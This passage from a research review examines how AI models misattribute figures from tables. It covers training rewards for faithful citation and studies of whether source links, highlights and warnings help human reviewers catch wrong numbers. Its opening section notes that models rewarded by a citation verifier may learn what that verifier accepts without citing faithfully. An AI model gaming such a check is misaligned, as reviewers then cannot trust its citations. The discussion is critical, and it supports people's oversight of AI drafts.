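A reward can also fail to penalize a citation that points to the wrong place. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's reward has a term for citing cells that exist, which a citation to the 2024 margin would satisfy. Another term measures whether the cited cells support the step, but its verifier receives only the values in those cells. In the running example, that could be just "12.4%". The year is in the table's header, which the model can't cite, so the verifier can't distinguish a 2024 margin from a 2025 one.

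With this reward, the average faithfulness score rose from 0.22 to 0.83. The same verifier supplied both the reward and the score, so the models may have partly learned what that verifier accepts. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy point out that faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.03 for one model when they removed the faithfulness reward, but this would also happen if the model had only learned to satisfy the verifier. The improvement in accuracy that they also note probably had another cause, because accuracy stayed about the same without the faithfulness reward. They agree that people need to check the results.

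They also rewarded models for citing few cells, because without this reward the models cited five or six per step instead of one or two. The reward starts to fall above three cells, so a correct annual total that cites four quarterly cells would earn slightly less.

A stricter approach compares the citations with a list of the right cells. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) rewards the overlap between the two. Jiang and colleagues count a citation as a match only if its row, column and value all agree with the same cell on the list. Their reward is

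2M / (P + L)

where *M* is the number of matches, *P* is the number of cells the model cited and *L* is the number on the list. For the 8.6% growth rate, the list has two revenue cells. Citing both earns 1, while adding an irrelevant margin lowers the reward to 4/5. Citing the 2024 margin for a 2025 figure earns nothing.

This is close to a direct reward for tracing figures, but it needs a list of the right cells for every training question. The benefit was also small. Rewarding only the final answer and its format gave an average accuracy of 85.01%. Adding the reward for cells raised it to 85.11%, and also rewarding correct calculations raised it to 85.45%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on checked examples, which may have left less for the reward to improve.

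For research agents, *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward that breaks a question into smaller facts. It checks whether the agent has identified the people or things involved, whether the cited web pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. This last check gives no credit for a true citation that is irrelevant to the answer. The questions must come with a known chain of facts, so the method uses synthetic ones. *SOAR* (2026) adds a reward when a search agent's declared source matches its evidence.

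### New documents and misattributed figures

Some of the gains carried over to new material. Pham and colleagues' method reduced errors at least as much on three sets of questions not used in training. Chen and colleagues trained on everyday chat requests and also found fewer errors in biographies and answers to factual questions. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested only on the same kinds of tables they had trained on.

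The results for tables are less encouraging. On five new sets of questions, Jiang and colleagues' training raised average accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. But the gain came entirely from FinMMR, a set of financial questions with images, where accuracy rose by 15.7 points. The average across the other four sets fell slightly, with a drop of about one point on FinQA, which also covers company finances.

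None of these studies measured invented and misattributed figures separately. Li and Liu looked for amounts that weren't in the input, so a real amount with the wrong label would usually have passed. Jiang and colleagues came closest by having a language model classify errors before and after all of their training, but they had no category for invented values. Values taken from the wrong row, column or header fell from 27 to 18, a drop small enough to be chance, and misread or missed cells fell from 57 to 42.

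If about four in five wrong figures are misattributed rather than invented, as in the AI-written papers described earlier, training that completely stopped models from inventing figures would remove only one in five of the wrong figures.

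## Does showing the source of each figure help reviewers catch errors?

Showing the source makes checking faster, but it doesn't always help people catch more errors. In the experiment most relevant to misattributed figures, people found errors about as often with links to the source as without them. Links and panels helped much more in other experiments, probably because they showed readers the right information or a warning.

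Reviewers still have to catch cases where a model uses a real value that belongs to something else, because neither code that inserts figures nor training reliably prevents this error.

### Swapped statistics in basketball summaries

In SymGen, the model writes field names and code inserts the values. A reader can hover over a number to see which field it came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test whether this makes errors easier to find. Each person compared four summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics and decided whether each summary was consistent with its table. Two summaries had hover links. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error, and participants earned a reward for correct decisions.

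The researchers planted an error by replacing one field name in a correct summary with another whose value differed by no more than two units. In an example from the practice rounds, the text gives Stephen Curry 38 points, but he scored 37. Hovering over the 38 shows that it is the team's three-point shooting percentage.

The experiment is especially relevant because its planted errors are misattributed figures, like most of the unsupported figures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers.

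People were equally likely to find the errors with and without the links. The links did change other things:

| Average | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Time per summary | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the decision (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The 20% saving in time is useful. At those speeds, a reviewer could check about 26% more summaries in an hour and find the same share of the errors. The rise in confidence, about 5% by the paper's count, is less welcome because people didn't find more errors. The rise is small, though, and the averages don't show whether people became more confident in their right decisions or their wrong ones.

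The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. About half of the 240 summaries would have contained an error, leaving around 60 flawed summaries with links and 60 without. The share of errors found would have to differ between the two groups by roughly 15 percentage points or more to be distinguishable from chance.

### Why a matching number can mislead

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues didn't test why the links failed to improve accuracy, but the design of the experiment suggests a reason. A SymGen link leads to the field that supplied the number, so even a wrong number in the text matches the highlighted cell. The reviewer can spot the error only by checking the field's label. A reviewer who hovers over Curry's 38, sees a 38 in the table and moves on will miss the error. Without the link, the reviewer has to look up Curry's points and will find 37.

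In the running example, a link from the wrong-year margin would also lead to a cell that shows 12.4%, so the reviewer would have to notice that the cell is for 2024.

The mismatched labels in the experiment were probably easier to catch than a wrong year. A game in this collection has about 640 fields on average, so the replacement often came from a different player or statistic. "2024" in place of "2025" is much easier to overlook than a shooting percentage in place of points. Participants had also just seen what such an error looks like in the practice round. Links might therefore help less with a financial report than they did here, unless the display makes the year hard to miss.

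### Medical notes for patients

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, found a much larger benefit. They had people read AI summaries of medical notes next to the original notes. With the links switched on, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. For example, hovering over "abnormal heart sound" highlighted "II/VI SEM at apex", shorthand for a heart murmur.

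The analysis covers 20 people, most of them from a university-affiliated advisory council of patients and family members. In the first part, each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained errors, two with links and two without. GPT-4 had made these errors itself, and they weren't specifically about numbers. For example, one summary mentioned additional tests to monitor blood pressure, but the note only described the patient's high blood pressure as stable. In the second part, they answered four similar questions about summaries that doctors had verified.

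Each question had five options, and readers had to select all the correct ones and no others. Someone guessing at random would answer correctly about 3% of the time.

| Correct answers | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Summary contained an error | 28 of 40 (70%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Doctors had verified the summary | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The improvement on summaries with errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement on verified summaries could be (p = .08). Readers were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9 on questions about summaries with errors.

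The right-hand column shows that a summary can easily mislead readers even when they can see the source. Readers without links got three-quarters of the answers right when the summary was accurate, but only one in eight when it wasn't. The questions differed between the two conditions, so the comparison is rough, but most of these readers seem to have relied on the summary. Readers without links were also about as confident as those with them.

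This result may overstate how much links would help a reviewer. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote the questions so that a reader had to resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note, so each question pointed to the part of the summary that was wrong. A reviewer has no such hint and has to decide which of a draft's many statements to check. The study also measured whether people answered correctly, not whether they noticed that the summary was wrong.

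### A link to the origin or a link to the topic

The two experiments used different kinds of links, which may explain much of the difference in their results. SymGen records which field each number came from. In *Traceable Text*, GPT-4 first wrote the summary, then split it into claims and looked for the passage in the note that corresponded to each one. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that links made this way don't necessarily reflect how the model produced the summary.

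A link added after the text is written is a worse record of where a figure came from, but it can be better for finding errors because it leads to the source's passage on the same topic, which may contradict the summary if the summary is wrong. For example, a summary might give the 2025 margin as 12.4%, which is the 2024 figure. A link to the figure's origin leads to the 2024 cell, where the number matches, while a link to the topic leads to the 2025 cell, where the reader sees 11.8%.

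Among the wrong figures in the running example, the kind of link changes what the reader sees only for the misattributed one. Both kinds would lead from "$421.6 million" or "$412.6 billion" to a cell containing $412.6 million. For revenue growth of 7.9%, both would lead to the two revenue cells, and the reader would still need the formula. For the invented retention rate, the table has nothing to link to.

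A drafting system could keep the field name that the model used and also have separate software find the cell for the quantity, entity and period that the sentence describes. If the two methods led to different cells, the display could warn the reader. None of these experiments tested this combination.

Links to sources can be wrong too. When doctors checked 159 of the links in *Traceable Text*, they found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary, so a strange link can be a sign of such an error. But Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a link to an unrelated passage could also lead a reader to overestimate a claim's accuracy.

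### Panels that mark the mismatch

Law and colleagues tested a display that points out the error. Their chatbot records the steps of each analysis in a reference table, and a panel shows the steps behind a claim. They ran two online experiments, each with 90 people whose work related to data analysis. Everyone rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group of 30 saw the panel, another saw the Python code and its output, and a third saw only the statements.

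In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. The average rating was 2.55 with the panel, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with no explanation. The difference between the panel and the code could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misreported a correct result, such as "over 2,000 times higher" when the analysis gave 1,844. The other two left out a filter, so the share for visitors of all ages appeared as the share for one age group. The panel marked each mismatch in red.

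| Group | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with the mismatch in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |

The people with the panel distinguished correct statements from wrong ones very well. Those without an explanation rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones, because they had no data to check them against. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether links help. In the basketball and medical experiments, by contrast, everyone had the source, and only the links differed.

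The comparison with the code group is more useful because that group could have found the errors. But reading code is hard, and 16 of the 30 people in the group had at most a beginner's experience of it. One participant with code concluded that the facts mostly matched the outputs. The code group also rated the chatbot as more reliable overall (1.80) than the panel group did (0.77), although both groups saw the same wrong statements.

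The larger limitation is that the red marks were always right. The researchers planted the errors and marked them in the panel, which stayed open so that nobody had to hover over anything. The experiment shows that people believe a correct warning when they can see the evidence beside it, but not whether they would have noticed the error in the same panel without the red marks. To catch the missing age filter, they would have had to notice that a step had been left out.

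In practice, a second AI agent would decide what to mark, and many of its marks could be false alarms, as with the model judges described earlier. Missed errors could be worse, because the prototype highlights passing claims in blue, and people might rate a wrong figure in blue as highly as a correct one. Law and colleagues tested neither situation. They also note that they measured how accurate statements seemed, not whether people made better decisions.

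Their result fits earlier work that they cite. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment on general questions and found that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies.

### Highlights, colors and calculation steps

Highlighting can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the important facts in a question and again where it uses them in its answer. People had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They took about 47 seconds with highlights, 15 seconds less than without. They judged correct answers more accurately with highlights, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was correct.

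An overall accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose a draft has 100 figures, of which 5 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Correct figures accepted | Wrong figures caught | Right decisions | Errors left in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 90 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 94 | 1 |
| With highlights | 95 of 95 | 2 of 5 | 97 | 3 |

In this invented example, the reviewer with highlights makes more correct decisions but leaves three times as many errors in the draft, so a study should report reviewers' accuracy on correct and incorrect material separately.

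Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared source links and marked errors directly. They showed 104 employees of a technology company the same AI answer about Beyoncé's films in several designs. About half of the answer was wrong, and the source was a paragraph from Wikipedia. The employees rated, from 1 to 7, how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy:

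| Design | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.29 |
| Color on words that the source doesn't support | 4.88 |
| Numbered references to sentences in the source | 3.81 |
| Highlighted passages in the source | 3.81 |

Checking felt easier when the doubtful words were colored, but harder with either design that pointed to the source. Some participants found the designs overwhelming or distracting. Both source designs still raised trust in the system, even though the answer was no more accurate than before.

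These are only ratings, and they have some weaknesses. Everyone saw the same answer in each design, with the plain text first and the source designs last, so people could have been tired of it by the end. The source was a single paragraph, which is easy enough to read without help. Do and colleagues wrote the factuality scores by hand, so the colors, like the red marks in Law and colleagues' panel, were more dependable than those of a real system.

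For derived figures, reviewers need to see the calculation as well as the inputs. Some relevant evidence comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), in which 125 people looked for errors in AI solutions to math problems. They found 73.5% of the errors with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with interactive versions of the steps. They found the most errors with a graph of how the steps connect, and were also about 10% faster with it than with ordinary text.

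A similar display might help reviewers catch a wrong formula, like the one behind the 7.9% growth rate. But the experiment tested only whether people could follow the reasoning. Because math problems contain all their own data, it couldn't test whether people would notice that an input came from the wrong cell.

### Hover cards and sidebars

Designers also have to decide where to put the sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people use an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a policy question. Each person saw the sources in one of four displays: a list that opened with a click, cards at the end of each answer, cards that appeared on hovering over a citation, or a sidebar with each source next to its citation. An AI model graded the essays on skills such as combining sources and judging the strength of evidence.

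No display was best in every case. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the list when the assistant gave only a few citations, but higher when it gave many. Based on the published coefficients, the crossover is somewhere between 14 and 24 citations, and the average participant saw about 26. Hover cards had a similar advantage on one skill, judging the strength of evidence, as the number of citations grew. The displays made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the assistant.

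The displays also affected how often people read the sources. Those with hover cards had 1.2 reading sessions on average, compared with 4.5 for those with the list. A convenient preview can apparently replace opening the source. That may be fine for a figure if the preview includes the row, column and unit, but it's a problem if the preview shows part of a table without its headings.

He and Liu planted no errors, so a better essay in this study doesn't mean that its writer would have caught a wrong number. The sidebar's advantage with many citations could still be relevant to a dense financial summary, where a reviewer has to compare dozens of figures with their sources. Confirming that would require a test with planted errors.

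### What clinicians liked

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested links from AI summaries to their sources in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. In video sessions, 46 clinicians and medical students read AI summaries of two fictional patients' records. Clicking on a sentence opened the original note and highlighted the matching sentence.

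The tool's average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 86.25 out of 100, and 22 of the 46 participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9 or 10 out of 10. Participants particularly valued being able to check a single statement without searching through a long note.

But Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that their study didn't measure how long checking took or whether anyone found an error. All three authors hold shares in the company that developed the tool, and two of them founded it. High ratings don't show whether links to sources help reviewers catch errors, because people also rated SymGen's links as helpful but found no more errors with them.

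The tool's linking method is a concern for figures. It compares sentences by their embeddings and links each one in the summary to the most similar sentence in the note. If the similarity is at least 0.70 out of 1, the software classes the summary sentence as verified. "The operating margin was 12.4% in 2025" and "The operating margin was 11.8% in 2025" have nearly the same meaning by this measure, so the wrong figure would probably pass. A reader who opened the link would still see the correct value, but the "verified" category would not help catch the error.

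Each sentence also gets only one link, so a growth rate calculated from revenue figures in two separate sentences would link to only one of them.

### Why the results differ

The kind of link and the presence of a warning explain part of the difference between the experiments, but the difficulty of finding the source without help probably explains more. The basketball summaries name the player and the statistic, so a reader can find the right row and column without a link. One participant said that doing so took longer but was still possible, and the results show the same.

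The medical notes were short, typically about 300 words, but patients may not know that "rhinopharyngitis" in a note corresponds to "sore throat and cough" in the summary. The links showed them which terms matched. A doctor reading the same notes would probably benefit less. An accountant would hardly need links to check a four-cell table, but might benefit a great deal from them when checking a 200-page annual report.

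The size of the error also matters. The planted errors in the basketball summaries were at most two units from the true value, so almost nobody could have caught them without checking the table. An experienced reader might suspect a larger error, such as revenue of $412.6 billion for a small company, without any link, and would then use the link mainly to confirm it. Reviewers can also miss small errors when both values are in view. "$421.6 million" and "$412.6 million" look similar at a glance, so it would help if the software compared the two and marked any difference.

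These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways, including the participants, the text and the measure of success. To test them separately, researchers would have to put the same errors in the same drafts and vary only the display. The most useful experiment would compare a link to the model's own source with a link to the cell that the sentence describes, each with and without automatic warnings that are sometimes wrong.

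### Trials with professional reviewers

The closest evidence from people who check numbers as part of their work comes from medical research, not AI drafts. Researchers who combine the results of many medical studies first copy data from each paper into a form, and a second person often checks the entries. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) examines software that links each entry to its place in the paper. *Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA)* describes how the person who fills in the form pins the relevant passage or table, and the checker clicks the pin to go straight there.

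In the trial, 26 pairs of people each extracted data in three ways. In two of them, one person extracted the data and the other checked it, once with the links and once without. In the third, both people extracted the data independently and then settled their differences. Roughly one item in six was wrong or missing with each method, so the links didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

One possible reason is that the person who made the entry also placed the pin. If that person took a number from the wrong table, the pin would lead the checker to the same wrong table, much as a SymGen link can lead to the wrong field. Pins can't reveal missing entries either, because nothing has a pin until somebody enters it.

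A search found no trials in which auditors, clinicians or other professionals checked AI drafts for planted numeric errors with and without source links, though one may exist. Without results from such a trial, a hospital or accounting firm can reasonably expect links to save its reviewers time, but it shouldn't assume that the reviewers will catch more wrong figures.

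## Do people check the sources they are shown?

People mostly don't check the sources they are shown. When checking was optional, they looked at the sources for about one answer in ten in one experiment and one in four in another. Showing sources can still reduce mistakes, but it also tends to make people trust an answer more, whether or not they open them. The experiments in the previous section mostly asked people to judge accuracy or gave them questions that led them to an error, whereas someone reading a financial summary at work usually has another task to finish.

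### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages that a search had found for that answer, while others saw pages from earlier participants' questions, which usually had nothing to do with the answer.

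Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation therefore made nearly all the difference.

According to the abstract, trust rose even with random citations, but the data support this only weakly. After adjustment for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the increase was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. The remaining 0.13 could easily be due to chance, with roughly 870 answers in the random group and 1,064 without citations. The 0.27-point difference is also puzzling, because readers couldn't tell that a citation was irrelevant unless they checked it, and few did. Part of it may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

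People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Just moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check. Some of these movements were probably accidental, which may help explain why 58% of people with five citations checked at least once, compared with 25% of those with one. People probably checked fewer than 9.8% of the answers with any care.

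People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that skeptical people check more. But people rated answers after they had the chance to check, so checking could also have lowered their trust. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because people chose whether to check. Even people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers noticeably less.

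A larger experiment also found that references raise trust, though only slightly. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Participants trusted answers with references 0.09 points more, on a 7-point scale, than the same text without them.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also prepared a version in which a broken or irrelevant link replaced one reference. Each person in the reference group saw three of these. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions, which could be chance, and a drop of more than about 0.05 points is unlikely given the data. The bad link made no detectable difference even in the first answer, where people spent the most time.

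This is limited evidence about how wrong sources affect trust. The researchers replaced only one reference in each answer, so the others could still have supported it. Five of the seven bad links were broken. The other two worked but led to irrelevant pages, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall in trust. Those two are more relevant to checking figures, because a link from a misattributed figure usually works.

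### When sources reduce mistakes

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI assistant suggested an answer to each, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with three links, an explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant.

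| What the assistant provided | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with correct ones by 6. Explanations raised agreement with both wrong and correct answers. In the last row, which is closest to an AI draft with citations, people still agreed with more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

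People clicked on a source for 26% of the answers that included sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

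When people were shown a wrong answer and opened a source for it, they still got the question wrong 63% of the time. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The problem was probably that the links went to whole web pages, where readers had to find the right fact themselves. A link to a labeled table cell would require much less searching.

### Trust and reliance are different measures

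These results seem to conflict because the experiments measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people repeated a wrong one. Sources can raise people's trust and still make them less likely to repeat a wrong answer, and something close to this happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though most of those answers were still wrong.

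The tasks also differed. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people asked whatever they liked and only had to give a rating. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer a hard question, half of the suggestions were wrong, and the sources were usually enough to determine the right answer. Sources are unusually likely to help under those conditions. The basketball experiment in the previous section suggests that links would help less with misattributed figures.

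Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients or staff. They separate three things that studies often combine:

- *Skepticism* is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- *Verification* is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error.
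- *Reliance* is letting the answer affect a decision.

A reviewer can fail at any of these. They may doubt the 12.4% but not look it up, look it up and miss the year, or notice the problem and use the figure anyway because a deadline is close. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism, so most of this research can't show why people accepted a wrong answer.

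### False details that replace the source

People can accept a false claim even after they have read the correct information. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants. Participants read standardized information about medications, received an AI reply with milder or more severe hallucinations, and chose a medication.

In the first study, more severe hallucinations changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed a drug's speed against how long it lasts. People were also more likely to mistake where a claim came from, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism. In the second study, people explained their choice aloud. When the hallucinations were more severe, they used more of the false content, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. The effects were more limited when people later passed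 the information on or reflected on it. The abstract doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

Misremembering where a claim came from could be a particular problem for reviewers. Suppose an analyst reads the results table, then an AI draft that attributes a 12.4% margin in 2025 to "continued cost discipline". The explanation makes the figure easier to remember, and the analyst may later believe that 12.4% came from the table. Checking figures before discussing what they mean is probably safer, though the studies didn't test this.

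### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Some health systems give doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which the doctors can send, edit or replace with their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. They didn't consistently save time, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

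Checking a draft may even take longer than writing one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the message themselves.

A draft that looks good enough to send after a quick look but contains one wrong dose is riskier than a poor draft, which a doctor can ignore with little loss. The number of edits doesn't reliably show that risk, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting, shorten the message and still miss the wrong dose.

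Human review can work well when it is required. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were very common, so the reviewers had good reason to read closely. Speech-recognition errors also often produce odd words that stand out, while a wrong figure in an AI draft usually reads naturally. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

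### Is a check worth the effort?

One explanation for missed errors is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. On this view, a reviewer checks a figure if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the figure is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is what the error would cost the reviewer, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose checking a figure takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes the reviewer 30 minutes to correct later. If 5% of figures are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes, slightly more than the minute it takes. If 1% are wrong, it saves only about 14 seconds, so it isn't worthwhile. A link to the source that cut the check to 10 seconds would make it worthwhile even at the 1% rate, provided the check still found 80% of errors.

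Blanchard and colleagues interpret Kim and colleagues' results to mean that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. People clicked on sources slightly less often when there was an explanation (23.6% of the time on average, against 28.1%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Other details of that experiment fit the same explanation. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. All participants received $3.75, so they apparently had no financial reason to spend the extra minute. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people worked with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%. People may feel that checking is more worthwhile when they know a researcher is watching, but the two studies differed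 in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

The formula also points to a problem for organizations, because *L* is the loss to the reviewer, which may be far smaller than the loss to everyone else. If an investor loses money because of a wrong margin and the analyst who approved the draft never hears about it, the analyst has saved a minute by skipping the check and lost nothing.

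### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The second explanation is the *low-prevalence effect*. People searching for something, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. A similar effect is plausible when people check figures in a draft, but this is an inference, because the effect is best known from visual searches.

Suppose a figure looks odd to a reviewer 80% of the time when it's wrong and 10% of the time when it's right. The chance that an odd-looking figure is really wrong depends on how common errors are:

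| Share of figures that are wrong | Chance that an odd-looking figure is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 2% | 14% |

At 2%, about six of every seven suspicions are false alarms. A reviewer who has looked up a dozen odd-looking figures and found most of them correct will start to let others pass. The reviewer still notices odd figures as well as before, but needs a stronger suspicion to check one.

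Experience with a reliable tool also makes people more willing to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

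As you would expect, people bid less after five failures than after one, but only 6 cents less. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate could reasonably bid up to $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. People had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may also have doubted their own ability. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people noticed its errors, so it is only indirect evidence about rare errors.

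How rare errors are affects how to interpret nearly all the experiments on reviewers. Half of the assistant's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment and about half of the basketball summaries contained an error, whereas leading models got only a small share of figures wrong on FAITH. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in these experiments, which is one reason to plant errors in routine reviews and measure how many reviewers catch.

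### Prompts that force people to think

Some designers try to make people check by interrupting them. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that requires the user to think about an AI output before continuing, such as answering a question. Buçinca and colleagues found that these steps reduced overreliance on AI suggestions more than explanations did, but that people disliked the most effective ones.

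Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question in AI-assisted writing. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five tasks, such as summarizing a news article or analyzing product reviews. The researchers had planted an error in each of three plans, and all three errors carried over into the drafts. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

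Overreliance here meant accepting a flawed plan or draft. It was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, a statistically significant difference. But neither question differed significantly from having no question, and asking both was no better. The abstract calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing overreliance. It did rank first, but the results don't establish that it works better than an ordinary "Proceed" button.

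Some of the other results are also discouraging:

- People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it had the highest overreliance.
- People who answered the assumptions question were more likely than the control group to change their rating of whether the draft was ready. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences and tasks.
- The adjusted analysis of accuracy contradicts the raw results. It ranks the assumptions question last instead of first, and makes the tasks with errors look easier instead of harder. A reversed code in the data could explain this, but until someone resolves it, even the ranking is uncertain.

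The questions didn't measurably increase the overall mental effort that people reported. The experiment had only 45 to 60 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Questions about a plan may be a poor way to catch wrong figures, because a reviewer can think carefully about the assumptions behind "compare profitability in both years" without looking at the margin row. A more direct check would be to hide the draft's figure, show the reviewer the table and ask for the 2025 operating margin. The reviewer would have to find 11.8% before seeing the draft's 12.4%. This would take longer than glancing at a link, so it would suit a few important figures better than every number in a report, and it still needs testing.

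### Warnings

General warnings are easy to add but seem to do little. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

Warnings may not protect the organization either. In one case the review cites, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

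Colored highlights can lower trust without leading to more checking. Li and Aral marked statements in orange if Google had found conflicting evidence or no evidence, and in some versions marked supported statements in green. Trust was 0.16 points lower than with plain text, a larger change than the increase from references, and people spent about five seconds less on each answer. These versions had no links, so readers couldn't easily check the statements they doubted.

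More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Reviewers of financial drafts, for example, might be warned that the assistant sometimes takes a value from the wrong year and advised to compare the year in each sentence with the column heading.

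Pointing out contradictions within an answer may also help. Three of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. These were only three questions, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, people usually accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, so software that detects such a conflict should mark it for the reader.

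## How should a draft or an assistant be audited?

Auditing a draft means looking for its wrong figures, while auditing an assistant means measuring how often it produces them. In a draft, people should check the most important figures one by one, and they can use software to narrow down which of the others to check. To test an assistant, an auditor can change values in the source and see whether the drafts change too. Accountants and clinical researchers were tracing figures to their sources long before AI assistants existed, and both have documented their methods.

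### Comfort letters

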